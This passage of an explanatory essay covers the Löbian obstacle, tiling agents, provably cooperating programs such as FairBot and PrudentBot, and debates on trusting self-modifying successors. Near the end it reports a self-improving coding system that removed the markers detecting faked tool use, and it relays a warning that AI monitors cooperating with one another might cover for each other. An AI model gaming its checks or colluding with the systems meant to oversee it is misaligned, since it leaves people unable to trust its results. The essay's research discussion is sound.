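FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot could defect against it at no risk. Bárász and colleagues consider this a fault. In their example, someone with a cold wonders whether to go out and infect friends. One could describe the cold virus as a player that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to spread it in return.

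PrudentBot therefore makes two tests, and cooperates only if the opponent passes both:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second test needs the stronger theory, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists. PA+1 can, so FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass the test, and cooperation then follows from Löb's theorem as before. CooperateBot fails the test.

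| | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate | both defect |
| PrudentBot | both cooperate | both cooperate | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | both defect |

A test involving some other program is unavoidable. Suppose a program chooses its move based only on whether its opponent provably cooperates with it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates back, just as CooperateBot does. The test gives the same result for both opponents, so the program has to cooperate with both.

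### Working out who cooperates

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents because they decide based on what can be proved about how the opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler modal agents. Their rules can be written as formulas in provability logic. Every reference to the opponent's behavior in these formulas is inside a box, the operator meaning "it is provable that", so a theorem of that logic guarantees that two such rules have exactly one joint solution.

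One finds the solution level by level, starting at level 0, where every statement □φ counts as true. At each higher level, □φ counts as true if φ held at all the levels below. Eventually the two programs' actions stop changing, and those final actions are the ones the programs actually take. For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true there. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects from level 1 upwards. PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at levels 0 and 1 and defects at every higher level. Level 0 corresponds to PA being inconsistent, which the extra axiom of PA+1 rules out. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the results.

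No modal agent does best against every opponent. For any two modal agents that ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. Another difficult opponent is WaitFairBot, which defects at every level up to some number K and then acts like FairBot. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defection by then, and the two never cooperate.

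Bárász and colleagues think that programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one might expect to meet, but they couldn't turn this into a theorem. They also don't claim that rational agents in general will cooperate, because real agents rarely have perfectly reliable access to each other's code.

The group circulated a preprint of the paper in 2013, after the April workshop. The version of 23 January 2014 lists its six authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who did what. According to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version listing the authors in a different order appeared at an AAAI-14 workshop. Apart from Slepnev's proof, the paper doesn't attribute its results to individuals, so nothing in it can be credited to Herreshoff alone.

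### Limited searches and simulations

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop somewhere, say at proofs of k characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) shows that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate once the limit is high enough. One might expect them to defect, since each seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on, which no short proof could contain. They cooperate because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Roughly, suppose PA proves that, for every large k, if a statement about k has a proof of at most k characters, then the statement is true. Then PA proves the statement for every large k.

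In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed simulating the opponent instead. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations almost surely ends in one that cooperates outright, and every program up the chain copies it. The drawback is that DefectBot occasionally exploits the program. The 2022 note on compatibility shows that the program also cooperates with FairBots that search for proofs.

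Löb's argument still appears in work on AI agents, for example in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, puts the theory of programs with limited proof searches into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), their system automatically writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

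Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open. DupocBot is a FairBot with a limited search, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so it would also turn a short proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally short proof that DupocBot defects, and vice versa. If either proof existed, both would, and DupocBot would find the first one and cooperate, contradicting the second. Neither proof exists, so by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

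The same paper drops the assumption that programs see each other's code in full, and gives each one only a belief about which program it faces. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that cooperate too well might cover for each other.

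## Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky announced the tiling draft on the discussion site LessWrong in June 2013 and asked for comments. The post received 259, according to LessWrong's *tiling agents* page. Much of the argument was about whether the paper's agents were relevant to the AI that people would really build.

### The case for starting with proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky starts from the way small risks add up. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, it will almost certainly go wrong within the first ten million rewrites. In an interview for MIRI, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein estimates that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Ordinary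 testing can't establish that a risk is that small, especially for an AI that has become far more powerful than anything its builders can simulate.

Risk doesn't build up this way with proofs, because everything that follows from true axioms is also true, however long the chain. The AI takes the risk of false axioms only once. Yudkowsky adds that the early rewrites would happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to apply.

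Yudkowsky admits that the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defends it with an analogy to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. Nobody could run such a program, but a person who couldn't describe it would be too confused about chess to write a practical one. Similarly, someone who can't say how an unlimited agent could trust its successors is unlikely to work out how a limited one could. He grants that the analogy might not hold.

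### One model among ten billion

Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that the chance of picking a relevant model so early was tiny, because for all anyone knew, 10 billion other models of AI were about as likely as the paper's. He expected the first human-level AI to have many specialized modules working together, like a human mind, with no mathematically defined goal. Early bridge builders faced trillions of combinations of designs and materials, and narrowed them down by experiment. Once they found a material too weak for any bridge, they could rule out every design that used it. Sinick expected AI to develop in the same way, and thought that safety research would be much easier once the likely designs were known.

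Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one design to another. By Sinick's reasoning, he argued, sixty years of AI research should have achieved nothing, because every program is different. He added that even a wrong formalism helps if it lets people say exactly what is wrong with it, as AIXI did. Sinick had asked why one shouldn't model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy instead. Yudkowsky answered that he would welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping the same basic values behind its prices.

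The two agreed on where they differed. Sinick saw no existing research program with a reasonable chance of producing human-level AI, so he could not tell which theory would be relevant to it. He thought MIRI's research had some value, but less than the best alternatives.

Developments in AI support Sinick on the choice of model. The strongest systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which don't choose actions by proving that the actions will achieve a goal. Yudkowsky never said they would, but there is also little evidence for his claim that the ideas would carry over. The best example of ideas carrying over is the work on cooperating programs, and it is hard to name a method of training or testing current models that depends on that work.

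### Would ordinary checking do?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, found MIRI's general picture of AI mostly reasonable but doubted that self-modification needed proofs. He suggested a tool from statistics, the martingale, which can limit the total risk over any number of steps even if every step is risky. Fallenstein worked out what this might mean:

1. Let X be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well things are going. Zero means disaster, and X never recovers from it.
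2. Suppose the AI acts so that the expected value of X at the next step is always at least its present value. Then the expected value at any later time is at least its present value too.
3. X is never more than 1, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that X is above 0.
4. If X starts at 0.9, the chance that disaster never happens is therefore at least 90%, however many steps there are.

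Fallenstein thought this restated the aim without saying how to achieve it. Steinhardt answered that restating a problem can suggest solutions. An AI might, for example, accept a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by as much. Yudkowsky asked where the guarantee for each step would come from, since test results become weaker evidence when circumstances change. The martingale shows that the risk at each step needn't be negligible, but it doesn't provide a way to measure X for a system more capable than its designers.

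The argument continued under Muehlhauser's post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt pointed out that an AI can pick changes that are easy to check. It could divide all the situations it might face into finitely many groups and record which groups can lead to which others, counting a transition as possible whenever it was unsure. The result is a finite diagram, and a computer can settle any question about where its paths lead. More generally, the AI could require every proposed change to come with a proof of safety.

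Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started with exactly this last proposal, and that the AI would need to judge its successors by the same reasoning people use to call it safe. The first version can't inspect the millionth, which its immediate predecessor will design using principles the first doesn't understand.

Another participant's example helps show where the disagreement lies. An AI bakes cakes in a box that also contains a red button. Pressing the button kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press it. The AI considers replacing a slow sorting routine in its code with a faster one. It can prove that both routines give the same results, so the change is no more dangerous than leaving the code alone. Ordinary checking is enough for this change, but not for replacing the safety module with a cleverer one whose verdicts the AI can't work out in advance.

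Steinhardt still objected that MIRI had no concrete examples, and that people predict their own behavior without running into Löb's theorem. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that people do manage this, but that nobody had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Fallenstein doubted that people manage it well enough, and argued that a digital copy of Steinhardt's brain that tried to improve itself through billions of changes would either lose its values or end up using machine-checked proofs. Steinhardt agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether some other kind of reasoning, closer to how people reason, could be safe enough. Fallenstein thought it might exist but didn't expect AI researchers to find it by accident.

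### What it means to trust a successor

Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the tiling agents paper defines trust wrongly. In that paper, one agent trusts another if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. By this definition an agent can't even trust itself, although it relies on its own logic every time it acts. Rogers argues that an agent has to believe, without proof, that its logic gives true results about the world, so it has just as much reason to believe another agent's proofs in the same logic.

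The decision theorist Abram Demski, who had worked at MIRI, objected in the comments. If L is the agent's logic and L′ is L plus the belief that L is sound, an agent that uses L′ can trust successors that use only L, but not successors that use L′. It therefore still can't trust an agent like itself. He also pointed out that the obstacle concerns proofs the successor hasn't found yet, since the agent can check any proof it already has line by line.

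Rogers then proposed that both agents hold the extra belief but accept only proofs in L. Demski thought that if this rule applied only to the successor, the successor would be weaker than its parent, as in the tower of theories. If it applied to the parent too, the parent couldn't hand over control, because L can't prove that doing so is safe.

Demski has the stronger argument, at least for agents that act only on proof. An unproved belief can't help such an agent unless its decision rule uses the belief, and Rogers doesn't specify a new rule. One could let the agent approve anything that reasons in L, but this resembles the special rule for exact copies and wouldn't cover a successor with better logic. Rogers is right, though, that the paper's notion of trust isn't the only one. Demski later wrote that he had been stubborn in insisting on it, and that the paper says only that Löb's theorem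 *seems* to present an obstacle.

### When agents weigh probabilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew that a real agent would have to reason with probabilities, and their paper shows why its methods don't simply extend to them. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the expected payoff is at least $20. One action pays $50 if a fair coin landed heads and $10 if tails. The expected payoff is $30, so the agent can prove that the action qualifies. But the part of the agent that suggests actions has seen the coin, and suggests this action only when the coin landed tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it acts, although each proof was correct.

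But the suggestion is itself evidence, and given that it was made, the expected payoff is $10. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If an agent has proved that 2 and 6 sum to 8, it doesn't matter who suggested those numbers or why. Probabilistic reasoning isn't monotonic, because one more fact can turn a good bet into a bad one. The agent could account for this by working out why it received the suggestion, but then it would have to understand the component it was supposed to be able to distrust.

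A parent has the same difficulty with a successor. The parent may know that the successor will act only when it calculates an expected payoff of at least $20. But the parent needs to know the expected payoff given that the successor acts, which could be lower if the successor's choices depend on things its calculation leaves out.

Limited computing power causes a further problem, because it is unclear what rule a bounded agent should follow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three possible rules.

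- Maximizing means taking the best of all possible actions. A bounded agent can't examine them all, and it can't promise that its successor will find the best one either.
- Satisficing means accepting any action that reaches a fixed standard. This is easy to pass on to a successor but demands too little. An agent that is satisfied with $20 may ignore an obvious way to earn $1,000, and it will approve a successor that does the same.
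- "Meliorizing" means accepting a change only if it improves on what the agent would otherwise do.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a meliorizer. It starts with some program and searches for proofs about its own code. When it proves that switching to new code has a higher expected utility than continuing the search, it switches. The new code may replace any part of the machine, including the proof search. In the announcement of the draft, Yudkowsky calls this criterion underspecified. What counts as an improvement depends on the program the machine starts with. The machine also has to estimate what it would achieve by continuing the search, which means predicting any better switch it might find later.

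It isn't clear, however, that Löb's theorem still applies once probabilities replace proofs. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that the natural probabilistic version of the theorem has to fail. Under that version, a system that proves "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ" also proves φ. Let φ be "the coin landed heads", and suppose the system can prove that it gives φ a probability of 50%. It can then prove that the "if" part is false, and so it can prove the whole sentence. The theorem would then imply that the system proves the coin landed heads, which it shouldn't be able to do.

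This doesn't remove every problem with self-reference. Fallenstein warned in the interview with Muehlhauser that arguments similar to Löb's also apply to simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. For example, the probabilistic logic that Herreshoff worked on can't assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle.

Demski nevertheless thinks a probabilistic approach is better. In comments on his 2024 post seeking collaborators, he writes, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. By his definition, one agent trusts another if it doesn't want to change how the other makes decisions. An AI that couldn't justifiably trust itself might have a reason to rewrite itself and drop its safety guarantees.

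The coin example can also show why tiling is easier for agents that maximize expected utility. Add a safe action that always pays $20. A parent that has to choose without seeing the coin takes the gamble and expects $30. If it leaves the choice to a successor that will see the coin, the successor gambles on heads and plays safe on tails, for an average of $35. The parent therefore prefers to leave the choice to the successor and has no reason to interfere.

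This argument doesn't require the parent to prove that every action of the successor is good. It assumes that the successor has the same goal as the parent, that its beliefs are the parent's beliefs updated on new evidence, and that only its actions affect the outcome, so nobody rewards or punishes it for how it reasons. The component that suggested the bad bet didn't meet the first assumption, because it saw the same coin but wasn't trying to earn money for the agent.

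The March 2025 results of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport belong to this tradition. Demski's wider project, as *seeking collaborators* describes it, is to prove tiling theorems for decision theories inspired by updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT chooses the policy that would have looked best before any evidence came in. A parent and successor that both do this judge policies from the same starting point, so new evidence doesn't bring them into conflict.

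The assumption about beliefs is the hardest to justify for bounded agents. A successor that thinks for longer also works out new consequences of old evidence, but ordinary probability theory assumes these are already known. Logical induction was designed to handle uncertainty about such consequences. The expected-utility approach therefore avoids Löb's theorem by relying on assumptions that real agents may satisfy only approximately.

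### Proving and testing

Even if proof is the right standard, it may require too many resources. Like the two-part agent of Fallenstein and Soares, the tiling paper's design has an untrusted suggester and a trusted proof checker. Checking a proof is mechanical and much easier than finding one, so only a small part of the agent has to be trustworthy.

The 2013 paper noted that machines still needed human help to prove theorems about large systems. Muehlhauser told Fallenstein that formal verification didn't scale well, because the computations become intractable and people have to spend many hours writing a correct specification of what the system should do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to handle this work and to prove theorems about all their own parts, though not about the outside world. For a component such as image recognition, the theorem might be only that the component always finishes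 within a certain time, or that it works under assumptions that experience supports.

Fallenstein's optimism about finding proofs has held up well. In the same interview, Muehlhauser named the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture that had resisted decades of effort. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). As in the tiling paper, a separate program checks the proofs, so nobody needs to understand how Claude finds them.

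Better provers can help show that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide what the specification should be. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise statement that mathematicians agree on, while "this AI design won't destroy the world" has none. Yudkowsky himself says that first-order logic is a poor fit for most of the world outside a computer chip.

Current self-improving systems mostly don't use proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system keeps a collection of coding agents and repeatedly has one of them rewrite its own code. It then scores the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the collection if it works. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, though no one could have proved beforehand that the changes would help.

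The experiment also gives some support to Yudkowsky's distrust of tests. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used tools, one version removed the markers used to detect the pretense, so it scored well without solving the problem. This did little harm because the system ran in isolation and people could inspect the results and discard a bad version. Yudkowsky's argument is about changes that nobody can undo, and a good average score doesn't protect against a bad one.

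### After the 2013 draft

MIRI made the trust problem part of its long-term program. In October 2013 Yudkowsky told the research funder Open Philanthropy that he knew of no technique for turning an arbitrary powerful AI into a safe one. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser compared building in safety from the start to how engineers write autopilot software. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) lists the problem as "Vingean reflection", the question of how an agent can reason reliably about successors smarter than itself. The agenda also covers error-tolerant designs and ways of specifying what an AI should value.

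Fallenstein had defended this early start in the 2013 interview, arguing that it might turn out to be a dead end, but that waiting until people understood how advanced AI would work could leave too little time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication first. By that autumn Demski was looking for collaborators on tiling but had no funding for the project.

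People still read the paper. *the loebian obstacle and why you should care*, written a decade after the draft, calls the idea relevant to alignment, although its author had misunderstood the paper for at least a month. In June 2026, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post on AI systems that keep learning after release, linked to Yudkowsky's announcement. One link is slight evidence of influence, but a system that keeps changing while people rely on it raises the paper's original question of what should stay the same.
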